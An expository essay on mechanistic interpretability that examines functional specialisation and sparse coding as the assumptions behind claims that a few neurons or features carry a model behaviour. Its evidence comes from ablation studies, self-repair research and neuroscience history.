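# Functional specialisation and sparse coding as assumptions behind localising model behaviour

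## The argument from two assumptions to a small set of units

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. They often report localisations, which are claims that a small, named set of the network's parts carries some behaviour. Examples include skill neurons, knowledge neurons, safety neurons and, more recently, hallucination neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers make the same three claims each time: a small fraction of the neurons detects a behaviour with high accuracy, controls it under intervention, and took shape during the model's first training on raw text rather than in later tuning. If such a claim is true, an auditor could watch a dozen numbers instead of several hundred thousand, and a developer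 could switch off a fault without retraining the model.

Claims that localise a behaviour to a small set of units rest on two assumptions. Functional specialisation is the assumption that the units responsible for the behaviour do little else. Sparse coding is the assumption that a network represents each input by activating a few of its many units. Either assumption can hold without the other, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other, although people often treat them as one idea.

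### Inside a language model

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the unfinished sentence "Diagnostic services play an" to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. The model's top prediction for the next word, with probability 0.75, was "essential", which begins with a vowel, as "an" requires.

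To get there, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. The stream passes through 32 layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between tokens, and then an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. Both add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

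h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its output. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can ask how much any one component added to it.

The MLP layer in its standard form computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the stream into a longer list of weighted sums. The function σ then transforms each sum separately (in the original design, it replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ converts the result into an update to the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Its row of W₁ determines what it responds to, and its column of W₂ determines what it adds to the stream. Its value on each token is a single number, called its activation. Llama 3 uses a slightly different, gated version of this layer, but it has neurons in the same sense, with 14,336 in each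 layer and about 459,000 in the whole model.

Directions, as well as individual neurons, are candidates for the parts that matter. A layer's activations on one token are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the neurons. If a layer had two neurons, with activations 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would have the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as "the last word was an indefinite article". (Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include curved structures.) Inside an MLP layer, the neurons are special directions because σ acts on each of them separately. Nothing singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a feature there may be any direction.

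Researchers look beyond neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. A popular explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, call superposition a central obstacle to localisation, because a neuron that helps to encode several unrelated concepts has no clear role of its own. Barez and colleagues more cautiously class superposition as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for all its features. To identify features directly, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the model's activations from a few active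 features in a large dictionary. "Unit" is the neutral word for whatever a study localises behaviour to, whether a neuron or a feature.

### Connecting units to behaviour

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, they could train a probe to predict from the activations at "an" whether the next word will begin with a vowel. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite models that encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

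Ablation tests whether a model uses a unit by fixing the unit's activation at zero, or at its average, and running the model again. Shilov and colleagues zeroed six neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction then became "crucial", with probability 0.33, which fits after "a" rather than "an".

They then repeated this on 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an" and measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. In the opposite test, they kept the six, along with four others that matter on a great many prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers.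 The median divergence was only 0.053. In the usual terms, the six are necessary, since removing them destroys the behaviour, and sufficient, since the behaviour survives the removal of the other units tested. They are sufficient only in a limited sense, because the attention modules and the other 26 MLP layers kept working normally throughout.

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with one from another run, whereas ablation deletes it. A researcher runs the model on "Diagnostic services play a", stores one neuron's activation at the last token, and inserts it into a run on "Diagnostic services play an". If the prediction moves towards words like "crucial", the neuron carries part of the difference between the two prompts.

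Both interventions can show that a prediction depends on a unit, but they don't by themselves establish what the unit contributes. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one song region of the brain stops the birds singing at once, yet birds with a permanent lesion there recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

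A circuit is a subset of a model's units, together with their connections, that researchers think produces a behaviour. Researchers have not yet shown that the six neurons for "an" form a circuit. Shilov and colleagues expect that some such groups will turn out to be circuits, in which different neurons perform successive steps, and that in others several neurons will push the prediction in the same direction.

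### Three premises

Localisation claims seldom come with their reasoning written out. It runs roughly like this:

1. A small set of units produces the behaviour and does little else.
2. On any one input few units are active, or few matter, so researchers can tell them apart and label them.
3. The search method finds those units and not stand-ins for them.

Therefore, reading the set is enough to read the behaviour, and changing the set is enough to change it.

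Premise 1, functional specialisation, says that certain units produce the behaviour and do little else. Tests of necessity and sufficiency check the first part but not the second, which concerns all the behaviours the researcher was not studying. Shilov and colleagues do have some evidence on the second part. Their full group of neurons passed both tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This is good evidence that the group is rarely decisive elsewhere. But a prompt is counted only if the group is decisive on it, so the count would miss a neuron that gave modest help to many other behaviours. The method also partly assumes premise 1 before testing it, because the search sorts neurons into groups that cannot overlap at any one setting. Shilov and colleagues list this restriction among their limitations.

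Premise 2 is sparse coding, and its job is to make a short list possible. If all 14,336 neurons in a layer each pushed a little towards "essential", every one of them would be a genuine cause and no list of six would be right. The phrase "active, or few matter" covers two different conditions, though. Shilov and colleagues rank neurons by the score

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's top prediction. The derivative measures how sensitive the log-probability of that prediction is to the neuron. A silent neuron always scores zero. A busy neuron can score close to zero too, if the prediction is insensitive to it. Thousands of neurons may therefore be active on "an" while a handful matter for the next word, and a study can find sparsity in effects without finding any in activity. (Keeping the top five neurons per layer, as this study did, produces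 a short list whatever the model is like. It is the later ablations that check whether the short list was justified.)

Premise 3 concerns the researcher's method more than the network. Cavus and colleagues examined hallucination neurons, which a probe selects using an L1 penalty, a training term that drives most of the probe's weights to zero. When several neurons are correlated, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons that their probes selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with an unselected neuron. A selected neuron may be an excellent detector of hallucinations while the model's own computation uses the neurons correlated with it instead.

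Even the six neurons for "an" raise this problem. With the rest of their layers set to zero, removing all six gave a mean divergence of 4.56 on a sample of 100 prompts. Keeping only the strongest, in layer 14, reduced this to 0.68, while keeping only two of the other five reduced it to about 0.2. Removing any one of the six had little effect, leaving the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. A search that stopped at the first small set to pass its test could therefore have stopped at different sets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the same problem in other neuron groups, where two subsets with no neurons in common could often each produce the effect. It concludes that a successful removal proves that a sufficient intervention exists but does not describe the mechanism.

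Changing a behaviour depends more heavily on the premises than detecting it does. A set of units that merely correlates with the behaviour is enough to detect it, for as long as the correlation lasts. To change the behaviour without harming the model's other abilities, a researcher needs a set that causes it, because altering a mere correlate has no effect on it, and that also "does little else". Even then, Barez and colleagues warn that finding and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour, in part because other components may take over once a researcher has disabled it. All three premises could therefore be true of the intact model while the edit fails. The argument also needs the set to be what produces the behaviour in the altered model.

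### Specialised without being sparse, and the reverse

Premises 1 and 2 are independent. Specialisation is about how many functions a single unit performs across many inputs, while sparsity is about how many units the network uses for a single input. The four imaginary networks below cover the combinations. Each is processing the last token of "Diagnostic services play an".

| | Each unit has one job | Each unit has many jobs |
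| --- | --- | --- |
| **Few units active on a token** | Ten neurons are active. One of them is silent except after "an", where it favours words that begin with a vowel. The other nine are just as narrow. | Ten features are active. All ten come from a pool of a hundred that every behaviour draws on, in different combinations, so the same ten also help with dates, French verbs and closing brackets. |
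| **Most units active on a token** | Every neuron is a gauge. One tracks only the number of words since the last full stop, another only the formality of the text, another only whether the next word should begin with a vowel. All of them show a reading on every token. | Every neuron is active. The preference for a vowel is a slight tilt across the whole layer, and other tilts of the same neurons carry everything else the model does. |

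In the network of gauges, a researcher could easily edit a behaviour but would struggle to find the right unit. Setting the vowel gauge to a constant value would disrupt only the agreement with "an". But every neuron in the layer is active on every text, so listing the active neurons would not narrow the search, and collecting the texts that activate the gauge would not help to label it. In the network with a shared pool of a hundred features, the features active for "an" are few and easy to list, but deleting them would damage dozens of other behaviours.

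Llama-3.1-8B has a mild form of that sharing. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that ranked among the five most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They named these neurons "always on", which slightly overstates how often they matter. Four of the 17 lie in the six layers of the "an" group, and these are the four extra neurons that the researchers left running in the sufficiency test. They do not produce the agreement by themselves, since the median divergence was 3.15 when only those four remained. But they are four of the ten neurons that suffice in those layers, and they matter on a large share of unrelated text. The set is therefore small, as premise 2 requires, but some of its neurons fall short of premise 1.

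Sparse coding requires only that few units be active at once, so a code can be both sparse and distributed. For example, fifty neurons out of 14,336 could be active, each of which also takes part in hundreds of other patterns. Sparse coding is easily confused with functional specialisation because the two are described in similar terms. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) introduces the sparse coding hypothesis as the "grandmother cell" theory, in which a neuron fires only for one complex thing, such as one's grandmother, which is an extreme case of specialisation. The paper contrasts this with distributed coding, in which a population of neurons carries the information.

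### Where the assumptions come from

The debate over functional specialisation began with the brain. In 1824 the French physiologist Pierre Flourens argued that the nervous system acts as a whole, so that exciting one point excites all the others. Later in the century Paul Broca, David Ferrier and others linked particular functions to particular areas of the cortex. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, an 1881 debate between Ferrier and the sceptic Friedrich Goltz seemed to settle the matter in favour of localisation.

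The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened the question with rats. He taught them a maze, damaged part of the cortex, and tested what they remembered. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, a history of his exchange with the Dutch scientist F. J. J. Buytendijk, describes one experiment on 19 rats with injuries to between 14% and 50% of the cortex. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that equal amounts of damage caused equal loss of the maze habit, wherever the damage lay. He used the term "mass action" for this dependence on the amount of damage.

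Lashley wrote that theories of localisation imply "the specialization of minute areas or of single cells for definite limited functions", and he thought the evidence was against such specialisation. He did not deny that areas differ. Destroying a rat's visual cortex abolished its trained habit of telling bright from dark, and damage anywhere else left that habit alone. But destroying the visual cortex also abolished the maze habit, even in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze, so loss of sight could not explain it. An area can thus be the only one that supports a certain behaviour and still support others. A researcher who tested only the brightness habit would have localised it perfectly but missed the area's role in the maze habit.

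Lashley's maze results are weaker evidence against specialised cells than against specialised places. He recognised that removing areas of tissue could not show whether the cells for a habit were scattered evenly through the cortex or did not exist. Ablation in a language model can distinguish these cases because it reaches single neurons. The six neurons for "an" lie in six different layers, and removing any one of them has almost no effect, so small lesions in one place at a time would have suggested that nothing in the model was specialised for "an". Mass action has no bearing on sparse coding, because Lashley measured what his rats had lost and did not count how many cells were active while they ran.

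The British physiologist Horace Barlow combined the two assumptions in his 1972 "neuron doctrine". It held that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. The doctrine assumes sparse coding because only a few neurons are active, and specialisation because each stands for a particular pattern. Hu and colleagues place Barlow at the start of a history in which neuroscientists moved from studying single selective cells to studying the information that many cells carry jointly. A result they cite from the prefrontal cortex helps explain this shift. Researchers could still decode the variables of a task from the population's activity after excluding the individually selective neurons, which were specialised by at least one measure.

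Sparse coding has since gained support that does not depend on specialisation. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) reviews two such arguments. The first is that a neural spike uses so much energy that, by Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate, well under 1% of cortical neurons can sustain activity at the same time. The second comes from the theory of associative memory, where a network that stores associations optimally has to use a sparse code. Both arguments limit how many cells are active together, but not how many different patterns a cell may join, so a brain could stay within its energy limit without having any specialised cells.

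The case against specialised units in artificial networks dates from the 1980s. Hinton (1986), in a chapter written with James McClelland and David Rumelhart, defined a distributed representation as one in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many entities. A local representation instead uses one neuron for each thing. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* describes local representations as easy to understand and to program by hand, but very inefficient for things that have components. A big yellow Volkswagen, for example, would need its own neuron, either set aside in advance or created on the spot. Having each unit represent many entities directly contradicts premise 1, at least for neurons, but using many units to represent each entity is compatible with premise 2 as long as those units are a small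 share of the total.

The search for features depends on an idea from Paul Smolensky, a member of the same research group. He held that concepts lie in whole patterns of activity, which are vectors, and that the individual neurons are just one possible set of axes for describing them. If he was right, premise 1 can be true of directions in a network's activity space even if it is false of every neuron.

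## Four things meant by a specialised unit

Researchers who call a neuron or a feature "specialised" may mean four things. The unit may be selective, responding more to one kind of input than to others. It may be necessary for a behaviour, or sufficient for it. Or it may be exclusive, doing nothing else. The argument for localisation needs causal evidence plus something close to exclusivity. Selectivity is the easiest to measure, because it requires only a recording of activations, and people often treat it as though it established the other three.

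### Selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience to measure how strongly a unit in an image classifier prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of ships and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit's average activation is the same for every class, and 1 means it is active for one class only. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, however useful that information is.

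For language models, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often a neuron is active, and ignored how strongly. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages through a model and recorded, for every neuron, the share of tokens in each language on which its activation was above zero. They rescaled these shares to add up to one, which gives p′_k for language k, and computed the entropy:

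LAPE = − Σ_k p′_k log p′_k

With seven languages, a neuron's language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is log 7, or about 1.95, if it is active equally often in all of them, and 0 if it is active in only one. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, left out those that were seldom active in any language, and called the rest language-specific.

### Necessity and sufficiency

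Neither of those measures involves changing the unit. Shilov and colleagues test groups of neurons with three scores, each of which is a KL divergence between the model's normal prediction on a prompt x and its prediction after an ablation. C is the group and S is a set of layers that it spans:

Nec(x, C, S) = D_KL( p_x ‖ p_x with the members of C in S at zero )

Suff(x, C, S) = D_KL( p_x ‖ p_x with all other MLP neurons in S at zero )

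LayerNec(x, S) = D_KL( p_x ‖ p_x with all MLP neurons in S at zero, C included )

The always-on neurons keep running in the second and third tests. A group passes on a prompt if Nec and LayerNec are both at least 0.7 and Suff is at most 0.2. A low Suff score means the group is sufficient. The LayerNec threshold prevents trivial passes, because any group would look sufficient if the model could make the same prediction without those layers.

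If the model was certain of the next token, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that token's new probability. The threshold of 0.7 then corresponds to a fall in probability to about 50%, and the threshold of 0.2 to a fall to about 82%.

A group can be sufficient without being necessary if it has a complete backup elsewhere, and necessary without being sufficient if it performs only one of the three steps a task requires.

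### Doing nothing else

Exclusivity is a claim about everything the model can do, so no experiment can fully establish it. The usual partial test is double dissociation, which comes from neuropsychology. Suppose that damage to set A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. That is weak evidence that A is special to task 1, because task 1 may simply be more fragile, so that damage anywhere would impair it first. But if damage to another set, B, impairs task 2 and spares task 1, fragility can't explain both results. Writing Δ(A→1) for the loss on task 1 after removing A, the test requires that

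Δ(A→1) ≫ Δ(A→2) and Δ(B→2) ≫ Δ(B→1)

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, extended this to four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) in three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated there. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text from each domain, subtracting the damage from zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The average damage to a set's own domain was between 1.82 and 3.37 nats per token, depending on the model, and the average damage to the other domains was close to zero (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons did 8.58 nats of damage on Chinese and 0.013 on English. When the same procedure was applied to school subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities,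 the damage was spread much more evenly across subjects.

The language result is a very clean double dissociation. But Armstrong and colleagues then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems in English. Removing the code neurons cut accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy was 29.3% without the random neurons and 5.3% without the code neurons. So the "code neurons" had at least one other function, which didn't show up in the grid because it had no column for mathematics. Perhaps they should instead be named for some operation that code and arithmetic share. A double dissociation shows that A does something task 2 doesn't need, but it doesn't show what A does in untested tasks.

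Sometimes the deficits overlap within the grid itself. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applied methods from research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, to language models. Its targeted lesions isolated circuits for distinct functions such as grammatical fluency, but the resulting impairments were highly entangled.

### Selective units that a network can do without

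Morcos and colleagues used their index to ask whether selective units matter more than other units. They had three image classifiers: a small network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They zeroed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew. (In the two image networks with convolutional layers, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which is one filter's output across the entire picture.)

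Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so selective units mattered less than the others, but this came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information, which, unlike the index, counts information about several classes, made no qualitative difference.

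Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that another team confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity appeared to be beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. Redundancy could explain the difference, since removing one selective unit does no damage if several near-copies remain. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation shows only what happens when a unit is removed from a network that relied on it throughout training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter for learning in the early epochs. Even so, a unit's selectivity in a trained classifier is still a poor guide to the damage from removing it.

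Language-specific neurons raise the same issue in language models, and the evidence conflicts. Tang and colleagues did test the neurons they had selected by entropy. When they switched off the Chinese set in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, GPT-4's marks for the model's answers to Chinese questions fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons left the mark at 4.18. But the sets were far from exclusive to one language, since switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish mark by 1.02, slightly more than the 0.96 drop in the Vietnamese mark.

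*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) applied the same selection method to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and found that removing a language's neurons had almost no effect on the model's scores in multiple-choice tests in three languages. Removing the English neurons changed its English score from 45.79% to 45.76%, and removing the Vietnamese neurons raised its Vietnamese score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%. Removing an equal number of random neurons did more harm in all three languages.

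To summarise such results, Le and Li use a score called LangSpec-F1, the harmonic mean of

precision = Δ_t / (Δ_t + Δ_o) and recall = Δ_t / S_t

where Δ_t is the drop in the target language, Δ_o is the largest drop in any other language, and S_t is the intact model's score in the target language. The score is high only if the target language suffers badly and the others do not. The entropy-selected neurons scored 0.001 for English, 0.000 for Vietnamese and 0.034 for Chinese, and the random neurons scored 0.127, 0.060 and 0.153.

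Le and Li's own method traces the model's output backwards through the layers and assigns each neuron a share of the responsibility for it. The neurons it identified as Vietnamese were necessary, since removing them cut the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%, but this also cut the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%. Removing the neurons it identified as Chinese lowered the Vietnamese score more (3.8 points) than the Chinese score (1.6 points), and these neurons had a lower LangSpec-F1 than the random set.

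It isn't obvious how to reconcile these results with those of Tang and colleagues. The choice of test may matter, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without being able to write fluent Chinese. However, Le and Li also had GPT-4o mark open-ended answers, and removing the entropy-selected Chinese neurons raised the Chinese mark from 2.37 to 2.67. Their smaller model was also weak before any neurons were removed. Guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, so its score could fall only 10 to 21 points before reaching chance. Armstrong and colleagues, who also selected neurons by activity, found large and specific damage. Selecting by activity evidently finds necessary neurons in some cases and not in others, and distinguishing these cases requires an intervention.

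A selective neuron might not matter, because it can be active only on Chinese text and still write into directions that barely affect the next token. Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking neurons by both their activation and the prediction's sensitivity to them. When they ranked by activation alone, the groups they found passed the causal tests on about 2.7% of prompts, no better than shuffled groups, compared with 9.9% when they included sensitivity.

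### Six neurons for "an", and one for copying

The six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, pass the causal tests for both necessity and sufficiency. The median divergence is 4.99 without them, about seven times the threshold for necessity, and 0.053 with only them and the four always-on neurons, well within the threshold for sufficiency. Removing the six changed the probability of the model's original top word, which averaged 0.57, by 0.42 on average. Predictions hardly changed for some prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an [example]", which the model can apparently complete by other means.

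The six neurons are necessary as a group, but none is necessary individually. Shilov and colleagues silenced the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the four always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six running and barely higher with any one missing. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. The effects of removing each neuron separately add up to a few hundredths, while removing all six together has an effect of about 4.5.

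Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions to the same outcome. Some of the redundancy may arise because probabilities level off near 100%. Suppose the rest of the model contributes 4 log-odds towards a consonant and each of the six neurons contributes 2 towards a vowel. With all six neurons, the log-odds of a vowel are 8 and its probability is 99.97%. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 99.75%, even though each neuron contributes equally to the log-odds. With two neurons left the probability is 50%, and with none it is 1.8%.

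Copying works differently. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model to repeat a name from earlier in the text. Given a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe", ending "should check the", the intact model predicts "Delta", and without the seven it predicts "location". Here, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both groups are necessary, but only the copying group has a member that is necessary by itself. (In this test too, the other neurons in the group's layers were silent. If some of them can stand in for the layer-23 neuron, it is less critical in the intact model than 7.37 suggests.)

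### Redundancy and self-repair

In the log-odds example, the remaining neurons behave exactly as before. But in many experiments, after an ablation, later parts of the model change their output in a direction that offsets the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it by comparing two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the predicted word's logit, which is the word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output from a different prompt and recompute everything downstream. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, because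 later layers that rely on the missing output should fail as well.

Downstream, an attention layer contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally push the leading word's logit down, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, might teach a network to cope with losses, but McGrath and colleagues could rule out this explanation because the model had trained without it.

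Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention module, on ordinary training text. They defined the amount of repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and a researcher who saw only the fall would give the head less than half the credit that its direct effect suggests. Rushing and Nanda found repair in several families of models, but it was erratic. For the same head, later components might restore very little on one token and more than the original loss on another.

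Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling, without any unit responding to the ablation. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before making its prediction. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Another part of the repair came from neurons that had been cancelling the head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which neurons they were varied between prompts.

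Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling is the general explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two "core" neurons in each model accounted for between 53% and 57% of the verdict's strength. They then adjusted the signal in these neurons by degrees. A dose of λ = 1 is the normal signal, at λ = 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Within this range, a later unit's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

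E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5, unit r opposes the verdict by 1.0 in the intact model and supports it by 0.5 once the core's signal is gone. A backup that switched on only when the core failed would instead stay flat and then rise suddenly. Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. They had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other units. But the straight lines suggest that much apparent repair is the loss of opposition that was already present in the intact model.

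Ablation can also overstate a unit's role when later components work worse without it, an effect Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Something similar may explain an odd result for "an". Removing the six neurons alone did more damage (4.99) than also removing all the other MLP neurons in their layers except the always-on four (3.15). With only the six gone, the other neurons seem, on balance, to have pushed the prediction further from the original.

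For localisation, the more common danger is that an important unit looks unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit research is limited, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the main ones still stand out. But the method can still fail badly, as it does on a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin between the two names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

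The backups are even harder to find than the three primary heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit by any score computed one unit at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This separated the backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. The method requires knowing the primary heads already. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the accuracy fell to about 0.40.

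Testing every combination avoids that requirement but is feasible only for tiny groups. Six neurons have 64 subsets, but 128 neurons, the largest group Shilov and colleagues allowed, have about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

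## Behaviours traced to a few neurons, and behaviours that were not

### One neuron for French

The smallest localisation is to a single neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such neurons in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons to detect more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, and measured how well the probes detected each feature as k was lowered from 256 to 1. If a probe works with k = 1, one neuron is enough to separate the texts that have the feature from those that don't.

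Some features have been traced to individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost exclusively on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on US patent documents. They call these context neurons because the neurons respond to a kind of text more than to particular words. One is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

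They then set individual context neurons to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose on the kind of text the neuron responds to and barely changed elsewhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

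The larger model may divide the work among more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that features sometimes split as models grow, so that a neuron for words in capitals is replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Self-repair could also explain some of the difference. In either case, a neuron in a large model can be an excellent detector of French and still have little effect on how the model handles French.

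It is also hard to show that a context neuron does nothing else. The French neuron is active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop activating inside comments. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the probe's test data, but paper titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section titles, so the neuron was specialised but mislabelled.

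For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", the probes found individual neurons that distinguished the compound from its words used separately. But on a wider sample of text, these neurons also activated on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. The feature is therefore localised to a few neurons, as premise 2 of the localisation argument requires, but none of them has only one function, as premise 1 requires.

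### Arithmetic

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not count around a circle of months, although it represents the months that way.

Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carries the sum. They looked for directions whose values, when copied from one prompt to another, changed the answer as the hypothesis predicted. When they copied these values from month questions into ordinary sums, the model answered with the hidden total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

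The sum first appears at layer 18. To find the neurons that produce it, they scored each neuron in that layer's MLP by

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

where d is what the neuron writes to the stream and R projects it onto the directions for the sum. A score of 1 means that everything the neuron writes lies along those directions. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold that the researchers picked by eye. Removing the 28 did serious damage, and keeping them while removing the rest of the layer's neurons did little:

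| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

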